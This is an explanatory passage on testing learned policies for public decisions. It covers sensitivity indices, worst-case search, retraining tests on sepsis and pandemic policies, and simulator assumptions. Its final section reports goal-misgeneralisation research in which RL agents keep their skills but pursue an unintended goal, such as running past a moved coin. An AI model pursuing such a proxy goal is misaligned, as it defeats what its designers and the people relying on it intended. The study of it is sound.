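A Sobol index depends on both the simulator and the distributions that the analyst assigned to the factors. In the example, narrowing the range of $x_2$ to between −0.5 and 0.5 lowers its total index from 0.75 to 0.43. If $x_2$ keeps its original range and $x_1$ instead runs from 0 to 2, the total index of $x_1$ falls from 1 to 0.31 and that of $x_2$ rises to 0.92. This reverses the ranking, although the formula for $Y$ is the same.

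Analysts often pick input ranges for convenience, such as 30% either way. Hart and Gremaud developed a test for how much that choice affects the sensitivity indices. They calculate which small change to the input distributions would move an index the most, then estimate the new index by reweighting the existing runs, so the simulator doesn't have to run again. Runs in regions that have become more probable get more weight. They limit the size of the change so that the reweighted estimates stay reasonably precise.

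They applied the test to a model of a contaminant carried by a current. The model had nine uncertain inputs, each uniformly distributed within 30% of its best estimate. The strength of the source was the most important input, but it fell to fifth under the change in distributions that lowered its index the most. Three other inputs had little influence under every change they tried. For this model, the analysis was a better guide to which inputs were negligible than to which one was most important.

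That version of the test keeps the inputs independent, but Hart and Gremaud's *Robustness of the Sobol' indices to distributional uncertainty* (2018) also allows them to become correlated. Correlation can lower all the total indices without changing their order, because much of what one input contributes can then be predicted from the others. For the sum $1.5x_1 + 1.25x_2 + x_3$, with normally distributed inputs of equal variance, raising every correlation from 0 to 0.5 lowers the total index of $x_1$ from 0.47 to 0.16, and the other two shrink by the same proportion.

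The test can also give false reassurance. It divides the possible input combinations into regions and raises or lowers the probability of each region. In a model of atmospheric convection, the indices first appeared robust, but only because the test had not divided the range of one input, so it could make only tiny changes to the distribution. Hart and Gremaud had to split that range themselves to allow larger changes.

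In the pandemic simulator, some factors should not vary independently. If the true death rate were 1% instead of 2%, the recorded deaths would imply twice as many infections. An analyst who halves the death rate but leaves the starting number of infections unchanged creates a pandemic that contradicts the death records. Such impossible combinations could dominate the results. It would be better to refit the simulator for each assumed death rate, or to draw whole parameter sets that fit the data, as Iannucci and colleagues did for England.

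The same problem affects comparisons between public policies. A study of water rights in the Colorado River basin, *Can exploratory modeling of water scarcity vulnerabilities and robustness be scenario neutral?*, warns that assuming that factors are uniformly distributed and independent could affect which factors appear most important and which policies appear most robust.

### Average influence and the worst case

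Even if the input distributions are exactly right, Sobol indices cannot show whether a policy ever does worse than the baseline. Suppose the learned policy's gain over the baseline is $3 + Y$, with $Y$ as in the example. A gain of $10 + Y$ would have the same indices, because adding a constant does not change the variance. But $Y$ can fall as low as −4, so the first gain can drop to −1, while the second is always at least 6.

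A worst-case search looks for such losses directly:

$$\min_{\xi \in \Xi}\ \mathrm{Gain}(\xi)$$

Here $\Xi$ is the set of parameter combinations that the analyst considers plausible. A simple search starts from the combinations with the worst results in a random sample, makes small changes to several factors together, and keeps the changes that lower the gain. It should run from several starting points, since a single run can get stuck in a local minimum.

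The gain, $3 + Y$, has a minimum of −1 at $x_1 = -1$ and $x_2 = 1$. It is negative only near that corner, in about 1.1% of the square. A random sample of 100 combinations has roughly a one-in-three chance of missing this region, and a one-at-a-time test from the centre always misses it, because the lowest gain it can find is 2.

A health ministry deciding where to spend its research budget needs the Sobol indices, which show which assumptions, if better known, would reduce its uncertainty most. If it is deciding whether to adopt the policy, it also needs to know whether the policy would do worse than the current one in some plausible pandemic. It might accept a policy that does slightly worse in 1% of cases, but reject one that causes thousands more deaths in those cases.

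The search should minimise the gain or maximise regret, rather than minimise social welfare. Welfare is likely to be lowest in a world with a very deadly virus, where every policy does badly, so we would learn little about this particular policy from finding that world.

The result depends heavily on the edges of $\Xi$. If the ministry considers vaccine delays of up to two years instead of six months, the search may return a two-year delay, and somebody then has to judge whether that is plausible. Because episodes are random, the lowest of thousands of results will often be partly bad luck. Running the worst combination again with fresh random numbers gives a fairer estimate. The search can also miss losses, so finding none does not prove that none exist.

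### Which conditions go with success or failure

A third approach starts from the outcome and works back to the conditions. *RoboLab* (Yang, Dagli and colleagues, 2026) applies it to policies for a robot arm. Developers had fine-tuned these policies on recordings of a real arm, not in the simulator used for testing, so the policies could not have learned the simulator's quirks.

For each episode, the method records the conditions $\theta$, such as how far each camera was from its normal position, and whether the robot succeeded. A neural network then learns the distribution of conditions for a given outcome. By Bayes' rule,

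$$p(\theta \mid \text{success}) \propto p(\text{success} \mid \theta)\, p(\theta)$$

If all conditions were equally likely beforehand, this distribution is higher where the robot succeeds more often. A narrow peak around the normal camera position means the policy needs the camera there, while a flat distribution means the position makes little difference.

For every policy, the distribution for the wrist camera had a sharp peak at its normal position, and the one for the external camera was broader. Success was most likely with objects about half a metre from the robot's base, probably because of the arm's reach. The success rates on two simple tasks, such as putting a banana in a bowl, agree about the cameras:

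| Condition changed | π0.5 | π0-FAST | π0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| External camera moved | 85% | 45% | 50% |
| Wrist camera moved | 60% | 25% | 10% |
| Objects moved within 10 cm | 95% | 55% | 22.5% |
| Objects moved within 30 cm | 62.5% | 35% | 17.5% |
| Shadows | 100% | 90% | 0% |
| Dim light | 90% | 70% | 70% |

The inferred distributions show how success varies with the conditions but not how common it is, so they need these success rates beside them. A policy that succeeds 80% of the time with the camera in place and 20% with it moved has the same distribution as one that succeeds 8% and 2% of the time in the same conditions. Yang and colleagues' description of the models as robust to lighting, with success rates of 90–100%, is true of π0.5 but not of π0, which never succeeded with shadows or overexposure.

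The camera distances also depend on the choice of units, because each one adds the shift in metres to the rotation in radians. A shift of 10 cm therefore counts as much as a rotation of about 6 degrees, and another weighting could change the shape of the peaks. The numbers of episodes were small too. Yang and colleagues note that with ten trials, a success rate near 50% is uncertain by about 30 percentage points either way. The contrast between the cameras is more convincing than any single figure in the table because it has the same direction for all three policies.

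For a pandemic policy, an analyst could ask which parameter values are typical of runs where the gain is negative. In the $3 + Y$ example, every such run has $x_1$ below −0.75 and $x_2$ above 0.67. This is more useful to an official than a variance share because it describes the dangerous situation. Only about 11 in a thousand random runs would be losses, so the analyst would first need a worst-case search to find the region and then more runs inside it.

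### Using the same mathematics to read a policy

The same indices help to interpret a policy if the output is the policy's action, rather than its performance, and the factors are its inputs. For example, the total index of unemployment would be the share of the variation in a state's expected stringency level that remains when every other input is known. Unlike a weight, this index accounts for how much the input varies. It also covers a range of situations, whereas a saliency map describes one decision.

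However, the inputs have to vary as they do in practice. A state's four population groups add up to a constant total, so any three determine the fourth. In realistic data, each group would therefore have a total index of exactly zero, even if the policy depended only on the epidemic. Hart and Gremaud's second paper explains that this zero is correct, because the total index measures the error of the best possible approximation without that input, and here the approximation can recover the missing input from the other three. Computing one index for all the epidemic inputs together avoids this problem.

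In *What Is Controlling Our Control Rules*, Quinn, Reed and colleagues (2019) used sensitivity analysis in this way to examine policies for four large reservoirs in Vietnam's Red River basin. The reservoirs protect Hanoi from floods, store water for farmers and generate electricity. These aims conflict because an empty reservoir can absorb a flood but has no water to release for rice fields or turbines.

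The policies came from evolutionary multi-objective direct policy search. In this method, the developers write a policy as a formula that calculates water releases from current conditions, using adjustable numbers. An evolutionary algorithm tests many sets of numbers in a simulator, varies the better ones and repeats. It produces a set of policies that make different trade-offs, in which no policy beats another on every objective.

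Direct policy search is closely related to reinforcement learning, since both adjust a policy's parameters according to how it performs in a simulator. The evolutionary version scores a policy on its results over whole simulations, while the pandemic team's algorithm used the rewards that followed individual actions. The pandemic team also had to fix the weight $\alpha$ between health and the economy before training. Evolutionary search instead produces a range of policies with different trade-offs, and officials can choose among them afterwards.

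*What is controlling our control rules* (Giuliani and Castelletti, 2018), a conference abstract of the work, reports that the search found policies that outperformed the government's operating guidelines on every objective. The guidelines were a sequence of if-then-else rules. The learned policies used the same information as the guidelines, so the improvement must have come from how they used it, which the sensitivity analysis examined.

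Reed Group's *Time-Varying Sensitivity Analysis*, a training page from the research group of one of the study's authors, describes the technique as a local, variance-based analysis plotted over time. In its simplest form, such an analysis approximates the variance of the release $u$ on day $t$ as

$$\mathrm{Var}(u_t) \approx \sum_k \left(\frac{\partial u_t}{\partial o_k}\right)^2 \mathrm{Var}(o_{k,t})$$

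with extra terms if the inputs are correlated. Each input's share of the sum is its importance on that day.

To see why the shares change, suppose a policy sets the release to 0.2 times the stored water plus 0.5 times the inflow. In the dry season, storage has a standard deviation of 10 units and inflow of 1, so they contribute $2^2 = 4$ and $0.5^2 = 0.25$ to the variance of the release, and storage accounts for 94% of it. In the flood season, the standard deviations are 3 and 8, the contributions are 0.36 and 16, and inflow accounts for 98%. The main source of variance switches from storage to inflow even though the weights stay the same all year. In a nonlinear policy, the slopes change as well.

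In the Red River study, the learned policies continually adapted their use of information as river conditions changed, and coordinated it better across the reservoirs than the guidelines did. Doering, Quinn and colleagues later used the approach at the Conowingo Dam on the lower Susquehanna River to find when forecasts of different lengths are valuable to operators (*Diagnosing the Time-Varying Value of Forecasts in Multiobjective Reservoir Control*, 2021). A dam operator could use such results to decide which forecasts to buy, and for which months.

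In the pandemic case, a daily analysis would miss the drift towards lower stringency over time. On any given day, the date is the same in every simulated run, so it has zero variance and therefore zero importance. To find the drift, an analyst would have to give the policy the same epidemic conditions with different dates, or pool the days before calculating the shares.

The Red River policies also differed significantly in which information they relied on, depending on the trade-off each made between floods, farming and power, even though they all came from the same search in the same simulator. An explanation of one policy therefore can't replace an analysis of the others, and officials who choose a different trade-off need a new analysis of the corresponding policy.

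## Would other training choices have produced another policy?

Choosing a different trade-off changed how the reservoir policies worked. Developers make many other choices before training starts, including the policy's inputs, the length of a time step, what the reward counts and the random seed. A retraining test changes one of these choices, trains the policy again and compares the result with the original.

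The tests in simulators with changed parameters kept the policy fixed and measured its gain over baseline or its regret. A retraining test produces a second policy, and comparing the two shows how much the learned policy depends on the developers' decisions. A policy may do well in every changed simulator even though equally sensible training choices would have led to quite different public policies.

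### How to compare two policies

An analyst can compare the two policies' average returns (their values) or how often each policy chooses each action. The most direct method is to count how often both policies choose the same action in the same situations. For a distilled policy and its teacher, this agreement is called fidelity.

Two policies can have the same value even if they never choose the same action. Suppose half of a hospital's patients are severely ill and half mildly ill, and a scarce drug raises survival by four percentage points in either group. Policy A gives the drug to all the severely ill patients, and policy B to all the mildly ill ones. Both treat 50% of patients and raise average survival by two percentage points, but they disagree about every patient.

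The action frequencies of two policies give only a lower limit on how often they disagree. If one policy treats 40% of patients and the other treats 60%, they disagree about at least 20% of patients and possibly about all of them.

A Rashomon set is a set of models that perform about equally well. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) defines it as all models of a given class whose error is within a chosen tolerance of the best one's, and warns that the same person may get a different decision when developers retrain or replace a model. According to *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025), conflicting decisions can do harm in medicine and law but are not inherently bad. It hardly matters which of two equally effective doses a policy picks, but when policies disagree about who gets a scarce drug, patients can reasonably object that the choice of training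 run decided their treatment.

When policies act repeatedly, their early actions can change the situations they face later. If two pandemic policies differ in April, they face different epidemics by June, and their later choices may differ for that reason alone. Testing both on the same recorded situations isolates how the policies themselves differ, and running each one separately shows its consequences. Either way, the analyst should compare actions rather than weights, because policies with different weights can act alike.

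### Five changes to a sepsis policy

In *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Ready for Practical Applications in Healthcare?*, Lu, Shahn and colleagues (2020) ran retraining tests on a policy for treating sepsis, which is life-threatening organ failure caused by the body's response to infection. Doctors treat sepsis with intravenous fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure), but they disagree about the best doses.

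The policy was trained on hospital records, without a simulator. The records covered 7,956 intensive-care patients from 2008 to 2012, with up to 72 hours of data for each. One neural network, the embedding network, compressed a patient's history into a short list of numbers. A second network used this list to estimate the return of each possible treatment. Each treatment combined one of five dose levels for fluids with one of five for vasopressors, giving 25 possible actions. The levels ranged from none to the top quarter of doses that doctors had given.

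The baseline policy made a decision every hour. Its reward was the fall in the log-odds of death within 30 days, as predicted by another network. For example, if the predicted risk fell from 20% to 10%, the odds fell from 0.25 to 0.11 and the reward was about 0.81.

Lu and colleagues changed five parts of this design and compared how often the resulting policies recommended each action for the test patients.

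| Change from the baseline | Effect on recommended treatment |
| --- | --- |
| Leave past treatment out of the inputs | Average doses increased 1.6–1.8 times for vasopressors and 1.7–3.1 times for fluids; some vasopressor at every time point |
| Use 4-hour time bins instead of 1-hour ones | Vasopressors 40% more often; fluids alone 34% less often |
| Reward long-term outcomes instead of immediate changes in risk | High fluid doses more often; in one version, the maximum fluid dose 40% of the time |
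| Replace the embedding network (an LSTM) with a similar type (a GRU) | Fluids significantly more often |
| Change only the random seed | Similar use of fluids, but varying use of vasopressors |

The long-term reward combined survival time with a score for organ failure at the end of the stay. A constant set the balance between them, and the policies varied considerably with its value.

The effects of some choices depended on others. Using 4-hour bins mainly led to more high vasopressor doses with the LSTM, but with the GRU it raised the use of fluids by 20% and more than doubled the use of the maximum fluid dose. The GRU policy without treatment history gave the maximum dose of both treatments most of the time. An analyst who changed one choice at a time from the baseline would have missed these interactions.

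The 40% increase for time bins is hard to interpret because some of it could come from how doses are counted. A patient who receives a vasopressor during one hour of every four has a nonzero dose in 25% of 1-hour bins but in every 4-hour bin. Lu and colleagues say that the doctors' own distribution of doses did not change with the bins, which is evidence against this explanation, but converting both policies to the same time scale would have been a more direct test.

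### Differences between random seeds

The random seed determines the network's starting weights and other random steps in training. For most settings, Lu and colleagues trained five times with different seeds and kept the run with the highest estimated value. The comparisons between designs therefore also include differences between seeds. Since the seed alone changed how often the baseline policy used vasopressors, it could also account for part of the change in vasopressor use under other design choices.

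The estimated values of the different runs were similar. Lu and colleagues conclude that many different policies look about equally good, and that training did not simply get stuck in a poor solution on some runs. But they acknowledge that such estimates can be noisy and biased. Some of the policies may be better than others even if we could not tell which from the records.

*A Score Is Not a Policy* (Chadha, 2026) reports a smaller example, a controller that decides when a puzzle-solving network should replace its current plan. With one seed, the controller replaced the plan at the first opportunity in 99% of cases. With another, it kept the original plan in 79% of cases, and with a third it used a mixture of schedules. Accuracy was between 46.7% and 48.6% for all three, and none did better than the best fixed schedule tested on the same network.

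Developers need to train each option with several seeds to measure the effect of a design choice. *Why2Speak* (2026) compares two reward objectives on a measure of behavioural dependence, with three seeds each. The scores were 0.046, −0.070 and 0.110 for one objective and 0.080, 0.110 and 0.063 for the other. The averages differ by about 0.06, but the three runs with the first objective span 0.18. With only one seed each, either objective could have scored higher.

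Even five seeds may not be enough. Rawat describes an analysis in which Agarwal and colleagues compared averages from five runs per Atari game and got false positives more than half the time. They recommend discarding the best and worst quarters of the runs before averaging. That makes sense for comparing algorithms, but a government deploys a single policy and needs to know how bad the discarded runs were.

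Trott and colleagues trained the pandemic policies with ten seeds and averaged both the social welfare and the published weights across the seeds. Their error bars for welfare show the standard error of the average. The standard error is the spread of individual runs divided by the square root of ten, so individual runs vary about 3.2 times as much as the error bars show.

Averaging the weights is riskier. If an input's weight for a strict level were 1 in five runs and −1 in the other five, the average would be zero and the input would look irrelevant, although it mattered in every run. The published weights may therefore describe a policy that no run produced. It would be more useful to give all ten policies the same situation in Ohio, for instance, and report the ten expected stringency levels.

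### A controlled test of time steps

*Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Sun and Tang, 2025) tested time steps of 1, 2, 4 and 8 hours on the same 18,377 intensive-care stays. Most earlier sepsis studies had used 4 hours, following the AI Clinician, a well-known 2018 policy.

Their policies earned a reward of 100 if the patient survived and 0 otherwise, so a policy's score is roughly an estimated survival rate in per cent. The learning algorithm excluded treatments that doctors rarely chose in similar situations. It estimated the doctors' choices either from a fixed set of similar cases or with a neural network trained alongside the policy.

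Sun and Tang also converted actions between time scales so that they could score all four policies on the same data. For example, a 4-hour action became the same action repeated for four 1-hour steps.

To estimate a policy's value from old records, they gave more weight to patients whose actual treatment resembled the policy's recommendations:

$$w_i = \prod_k \frac{p_{ik}}{q_{ik}}, \qquad \hat V = \frac{\sum_i w_i G_i}{\sum_i w_i}, \qquad \text{ESS} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

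Here $p_{ik}$ is the probability that the learned policy gives to the treatment that patient $i$ actually received at step $k$, $q_{ik}$ is the estimated probability that doctors would choose it, and $G_i$ is the patient's return. The effective sample size (ESS) measures how many patients effectively contribute to the estimate. For an 80-hour record, 1-hour steps give 80 ratios to multiply, while 8-hour steps give only 10. Multiplying more ratios makes the weights more unequal, so a few patients can dominate the result. Sun and Tang capped the weights to limit this.

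These are the scores on 1-hour data, where the doctors' own score was 94.1:

| Time step in training | Fixed set of cases: score (95% interval) | ESS | Neural network: score (95% interval) | ESS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 hour | 95.8 (93.5–97.9) | 48 | 95.7 (94.2–96.8) | 160 |
| 2 hours | 96.3 (94.1–98.0) | 47 | 93.8 (90.8–97.0) | 68 |
| 4 hours | 97.6 (94.0–99.4) | 26 | 90.6 (87.4–95.2) | 30 |
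| 8 hours | 93.3 (91.6–96.4) | 50 | 96.4 (93.8–98.9) | 16 |

With the fixed set of cases, the 4-hour policy scored highest and the 8-hour policy lowest. With the neural network, the 8-hour policy scored higher than the 4-hour policy. Both 4-hour scores and the network's 8-hour score have very low effective sample sizes, so the reversal could be noise. The test set contained about 2,750 stays, but the estimate for the 8-hour network policy effectively depends on 16 of them.

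Sun and Tang favour steps of 1 or 2 hours with the fixed set of cases, which gave the best and most stable results over the test data as a whole. The preference is modest because many intervals overlap. On 4-hour data, the four policies trained with the fixed set scored between 94.4 and 94.9.

The study supports Lu and colleagues' finding that the effect of the time step depends on other design choices, but it casts doubt on their finding that longer steps lead to more aggressive treatment. Almost all of Sun and Tang's policies most often chose no vasopressor and a low dose of fluids, whatever the time step. Excluding treatments that doctors rarely chose may have prevented more extreme recommendations. The two studies also used different rewards and groups of patients, so we can't be sure why their results differ.

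Both studies compare action frequencies, which cannot show how often two policies would treat the same patient differently. Sun and Tang add that many of their policies scored higher than the doctors but chose a substantially different mix of doses, which may limit the policies' clinical use.

### The objective is also a choice

Choosing a reward takes both technical and moral judgment. *medR* (2026) reports that a policy rewarded only for survival did worse than policies rewarded for improvements in the patient's condition. Survival alone is a noisy signal because a strong patient may survive bad treatment and a very sick one may die despite good treatment. The result does not prove that more patients would live under the other policies, because one of the paper's tests measures agreement with the doctors of patients who survived, which favours policies that imitate doctors.

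*The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (Zhao, 2026) recommends treating sensitivity to the reward as a primary analysis. Zhao argues that if small changes in the reward produce qualitatively different policies, the study has found a problem with the specification rather than a winning policy. Zhao also advises against expressing absolute medical prohibitions as large penalties, because enough reward elsewhere can outweigh the penalty.

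In the pandemic case, the odds-weight $\alpha/(1-\alpha)$ is the priority given to health relative to the economy. Trott and colleagues multiplied the federal actor's odds-weight by four and retrained the policies. This change would raise an $\alpha$ of 0.42, for example, to about 0.74. Average federal subsidies rose roughly 125-fold, from about $35 billion to $4.4 trillion, which is seven times what the government actually paid.

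The larger subsidies made the states stricter, which improved health. Paying the highest possible subsidy to about 330 million people for 404 days would cost around $7.3 trillion. If the reported totals cover the same period, federal spending on subsidies went from under 1% of that maximum to about 60%.

The subsidy recommendation depends heavily on a value judgment, since it responds strongly when the priority on health is quadrupled. That response isn't evidence of unstable training, because quadrupling the priority is a large change. An official would also want to know what happens when the odds-weight changes by 10% or 20%, since people who broadly agree about priorities could easily differ by that much.

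### Priorities inferred from past decisions

The team inferred the default $\alpha$ by assuming that each government's real outcome was the best available for its priorities. This conveniently gives every actor a weight without anyone having to choose one. It also avoids making past governments easy to beat by judging them on priorities they clearly didn't share.

However, the inference cannot distinguish priorities from mistakes. Suppose two governments have identical priorities and both end up with an economic index of 0.7. One acts in time and reaches a health index of 0.5, but the other acts late and reaches only 0.4. The team's formula gives an $\alpha$ of 0.42 for the government that acted in time and 0.45 for the one that acted late. The late government seems to care more about health because it accepted the same economic loss for a smaller health benefit. Training would then optimise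 its policy for a priority inferred from the results of its mistake.

The main result also contradicts the assumption behind the weights, that the real federal outcome was the best available. The learned policies scored 4.7% higher, so the real outcome was below the true limit in the simulator, and the slope of the assumed curve at that point may not reflect the government's priorities.

The inferred federal weight is also questionable because it depends largely on decisions that belonged to the governors. The ends of the assumed curve come from simulations with minimum and maximum stringency in the states, but the federal actor controls only subsidies.

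Choosing other weights does not necessarily make the comparison fairer. When Trott and colleagues quadrupled the states' priority on health, the learned policies consistently outperformed the measures the states had actually taken. The team explains that the learned policies had adapted to the new objective and the states' measures had not. In a fairer test, researchers would state the priorities first, as the team recommends for future use, and then optimise a simple competing rule for the same priorities.

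### Two explanations for a large effect

Lu and colleagues offer two explanations for a policy that changes greatly with a design choice. The choice may really matter, in which case the developers have to get it right. Or a seemingly unimportant change may have had a large effect, in which case the policy deserves little trust.

Developers can start by comparing the effect of a training choice with the variation between seeds. If the effect is clearly larger, they can ask whether there was a reason to prefer one option before they saw the results.

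Treatment history is the clearest case. Doctors are less likely to give more of a drug to patients who have already had a lot of it, and these patients tend to do worse. If a policy's inputs omit past treatment, these poor outcomes may look like the result of withholding further treatment, which would lead to an overestimate of the benefit of giving more. As expected, the policies without treatment history recommended far more treatment. Developers should therefore include it, although the three earlier sepsis policies of this type that Lu and colleagues cite all left it out.

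LSTM and GRU networks are conceptually similar, and Lu and colleagues know of no medical or statistical reason to prefer either. If choosing one over the other changes the treatment recommended for a patient, neither recommendation is reliable without further evidence.

The best length for time bins is harder to judge. Short bins give the policy more recent information at each decision, but they can make its estimates unstable when data are limited. Lu and colleagues suggest comparing such options in realistic patient simulations, where researchers can measure each policy's true value.

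To compare policies trained on different objectives, the analyst can score every policy under every objective. A policy trained to give health a high priority should score higher than the default policy on its own objective and lower on the default one. If it scores lower on its own objective, training probably failed to find a good policy. If each policy scores higher on its own objective, the difference between them reflects the priorities, and whoever has the authority to set those priorities should choose between the policies.

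Developers can also look for recommendations shared by policies trained with many different settings and have experts assess those separately, as Lu and colleagues propose. If all ten pandemic policies tightened restrictions early but differed on when to reopen, officials could study early tightening as a proposal and decide when to reopen by other means.

### Why agreement is not proof

Policies can also agree because they share an error. In hospital records, the sickest patients tend to receive the most drugs and to die most often. If the inputs don't fully capture how sick the patients were, high doses look harmful. Changing the seed or the network doesn't remove this bias, because it comes from the data.

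Lu and colleagues found a pattern that fits this explanation. For patients with little organ failure, the LSTM and GRU policies were five to seven times as likely as doctors to give vasopressors. For the most severely ill, doctors commonly gave the maximum dose of both treatments, but the learned policies rarely did. Lu and colleagues call these recommendations clearly harmful and suggest that the policies may not have accounted properly for severity.

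The ten pandemic runs likewise shared one simulator with a single vaccine date, so they could all have learned the same drift towards lower stringency. Another run in that simulator would probably have learned it too.

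## Which errors escape both checks?

A sensitivity analysis can vary only what the simulator contains, and people who read a policy's weights tend to approve of weights that match what they already believe. If the simulator contains a mistaken assumption that these readers share, a policy can look both sensible and robust and still fail. Finding such mistakes takes evidence from outside the simulator.

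### Causes that the simulator leaves out

Trott and colleagues state most of their structural assumptions. In their simulator, the virus has only one variant, nobody catches it twice, vaccinated people are completely immune, and infections never cross state lines. A given stringency level also has the same effect on transmission however long people have lived under restrictions. The team's robustness test rescaled the responses to stringency but left all of these assumptions unchanged.

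The team's comparison with real data ended on 30 April 2021, but training episodes ran for 540 days, to mid-September. In the summer of 2021, the more contagious Delta variant became dominant in the United States. Omicron followed that winter and infected many people who had already had COVID-19 or been vaccinated.

The simulated summer was much calmer. At 3,000 vaccinations a day per million residents, vaccination has made about 73% of the population immune by the end of an episode, so at most 27% can still catch the virus. With the invented transmission figures used earlier ($\beta^0 = 0.25$ and a slope of −0.02), the transmission rate at the lowest stringency level is 0.23. Multiplying this by 0.27 gives 0.062, which is below 1/14, so infections fall even with the state fully open. If restrictions are 15% less effective, the result rises only to 0.063. Late reopening therefore looks safe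 across the range the team tested.

If a new variant doubles the transmission rate to 0.46 and vaccination prevents only 60% of infections, the effective susceptible share becomes $0.27 + 0.4 \times 0.73$, or about 0.56. Each infected person then causes about 0.26 new infections a day, more than three times the recovery rate, and infections double roughly every four days.

The learned policy could handle this wave badly, because its weights favour lower stringency when more people have recovered or been vaccinated. An epidemiologist reading those weights in the spring of 2021 might well have approved of them, since they are right if immunity is complete and lasting. The policy's response to infections would favour higher stringency, but the policy was never trained to balance these two effects in a wave among recovered or vaccinated people.

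The simulator has no links between states, so a state that reopens too early harms only its own residents, and a state that suppresses its outbreak faces no risk from its neighbours. The federal actor could therefore never learn that coordinating the states has a benefit of its own.

Public fatigue would alter the best timing for restrictions. Trott and colleagues acknowledge that a second strict period may achieve less than the first because fewer people comply. Suppose the slope is −0.02 in the first lockdown and −0.01 in the second. A constant multiplier of 0.75 gives the right average but understates the effect of the first lockdown and overstates that of the second. A policy tested this way could still apply its strictest measures when people no longer follow them.

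The team concedes that even the link between restrictions and transmission might be partly spurious. If rising deaths frightened people into staying at home as governors tightened the rules, the regression's estimate for the restrictions would include both effects. Reducing the slope corrects some of this error. But the simulator would still lack the voluntary caution that grows with deaths, which would slow an outbreak even in a state without restrictions.

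The simulator's fit to past data can't settle these questions, because the data cover only the measures that governments took. Two simulators with different causal structures can reproduce the same history but predict different results for measures that nobody has tried. Economists call this an identification problem, and Rawat describes it as the defining challenge for researchers who work with observational data.

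Testing the policy in a different simulator can expose some of these errors. Another research group could run the frozen policy and a baseline that reacts to conditions in a model that includes travel, reinfection and voluntary caution. If the learned policy no longer outperforms the baseline when reinfection is possible, officials know which assumption to investigate. The analysts would have to translate the policy's inputs and its ten stringency levels into the new simulator's terms, and a poor translation could look like a failure of the policy. Different simulators can also omit the same factor, so agreement between them is more convincing if their builders worked from different data and theories.

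### People who respond to the rule itself

In 1976, the economist Robert Lucas argued that relationships estimated under one public policy may not hold under another, because people adjust their behaviour to the new rules. This is now called the Lucas critique. For example, employers who dismissed staff during a closure in 2020 did not know how long it would last. If a state adopted a predictable rule for reopening, many employers might keep their staff, and an unemployment response estimated from 2020 data would be too large. Residents who could predict the next closure might also hold their gatherings just before it.

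Zheng and colleagues claim that the AI Economist "does not suffer from the Lucas critique" because its actors adapt together with the public policy. The claim is partly right for the tax simulations. The simulated people learn new behaviour when tax rates change, instead of following habits estimated from old tax records, and some find ways to reduce their tax bills.

The simulated people learn how to respond to a tax, but the designers must still assume what they want and that they pursue it rationally. Each simulated person values each extra unit of money less as they have more, and dislikes labour in proportion to its amount. Zheng and colleagues showed that their method closely reproduces the taxes given by the economist Emmanuel Saez's formula in an economy where everyone makes one decision. This is good evidence that the training works, but it provides little evidence about real taxpayers,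 because the formula and the simulation both assume that people choose their labour optimally.

The claim is much weaker for the pandemic policy, because the only actors that learn are 52 governments. The behaviour of residents and employers comes from equations fitted to 2020 data, and these equations stay the same whatever rule the governments adopt.

For example, a simulated resident who receives the highest subsidy is exactly as likely to work and to obey restrictions as one who receives nothing. In reality, a payment might let an infected worker stay at home, keep a shop in business or persuade someone to leave a job. The simulator includes none of these effects, so subsidies can reduce infections only by leading state governments to tighten restrictions. The learned federal policy cut subsidies to a small fraction of the real payments, and the simulator left out most of what the missing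 money might have achieved.

Neither check would find this error. The federal policy's weights show when it pays a subsidy, but not how residents respond. Scaling the effects of stringency in the sensitivity analysis does not add an effect of subsidies on behaviour.

Rawat says reinforcement learning researchers have "simulator omnipotence", since they can easily try any action as often as they like. Economists usually work with choices that people made for reasons the data may not record. In the pandemic project, the policy could be trained on any number of simulated pandemics, but the equations for residents came from one real pandemic, in which governments often tightened restrictions because infections were rising.

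A staged trial would provide better evidence. A government could offer different subsidies in randomly chosen counties, then compare employment, infections and compliance. If it instead paid most to the worst-hit counties, it might wrongly conclude that subsidies cause infections. But people may respond differently to a three-month payment in their county than to a permanent national rule, so the Lucas critique also applies to the trial's results. Extending the scheme gradually and measuring again at each stage would show whether the response changes.

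### Cues that never separate in training

A policy can also earn high rewards by responding to the wrong feature of the simulated world. If two features always occur together, responding to either earns the same reward, so training may produce a policy that relies on the one the designers didn't intend.

The best-known example is in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained a policy to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin was the only source of reward, and during training it was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it to random places, the character generally ignored it and ran to the end, avoiding the obstacles as skilfully as before. They call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that the policy keeps its abilities in a new situation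 but appears to pursue a different goal.

An average score can hide this failure by making it look like partial success. In *CoinRun* (2023), a similarly trained agent collected the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, but a baseline agent collected it in 55.50%. The small difference may come only from the trained agent's greater skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

The CoinRun agent's internal estimates could also have misled an analyst. The agent had an actor, which chose the actions, and a critic, which estimated future reward and guided the actor's training. The critic's estimates were much higher at the end of the level, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to them. Langosco and colleagues then made the wall at the end permeable. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, but the actor moved the character through the wall and kept going right in all 114 cases. An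 analyst relying on the critic would have predicted that the character would stop.

The cue a policy will follow is hard to predict. In another experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem 89% of the time, so colour mattered more than shape. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, found that agents trained to reach coloured shapes tended to favour shape over colour.

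Brown and Young trained agents in more than 100 ways and tested each on 276 pairs of objects. The agents' preferences were fairly consistent. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs predicted the more popular object in 89.7% of the remaining pairs. An agent trained to reach one object and then another still valued features of the first, and reversing the order of training could significantly change what it preferred. Developers who retrain a policy for a new purpose therefore need to consider its earlier training as well as the latest stage.

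One remedy is to separate the cues during training. Langosco and colleagues greatly reduced the problem by placing the coin at random in just 2% of levels. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), varying the coin's position within the last fifth of the level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere.

Other tasks need more variation. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated mouse on three maze tasks. In one, the mouse had to find cheese that usually lay in the top left corner. With ordinary training on randomly drawn mazes, the mouse followed the wrong cue in two of the tasks until about 10% of the mazes separated that cue from the right one. In the third task, about 1% was enough.

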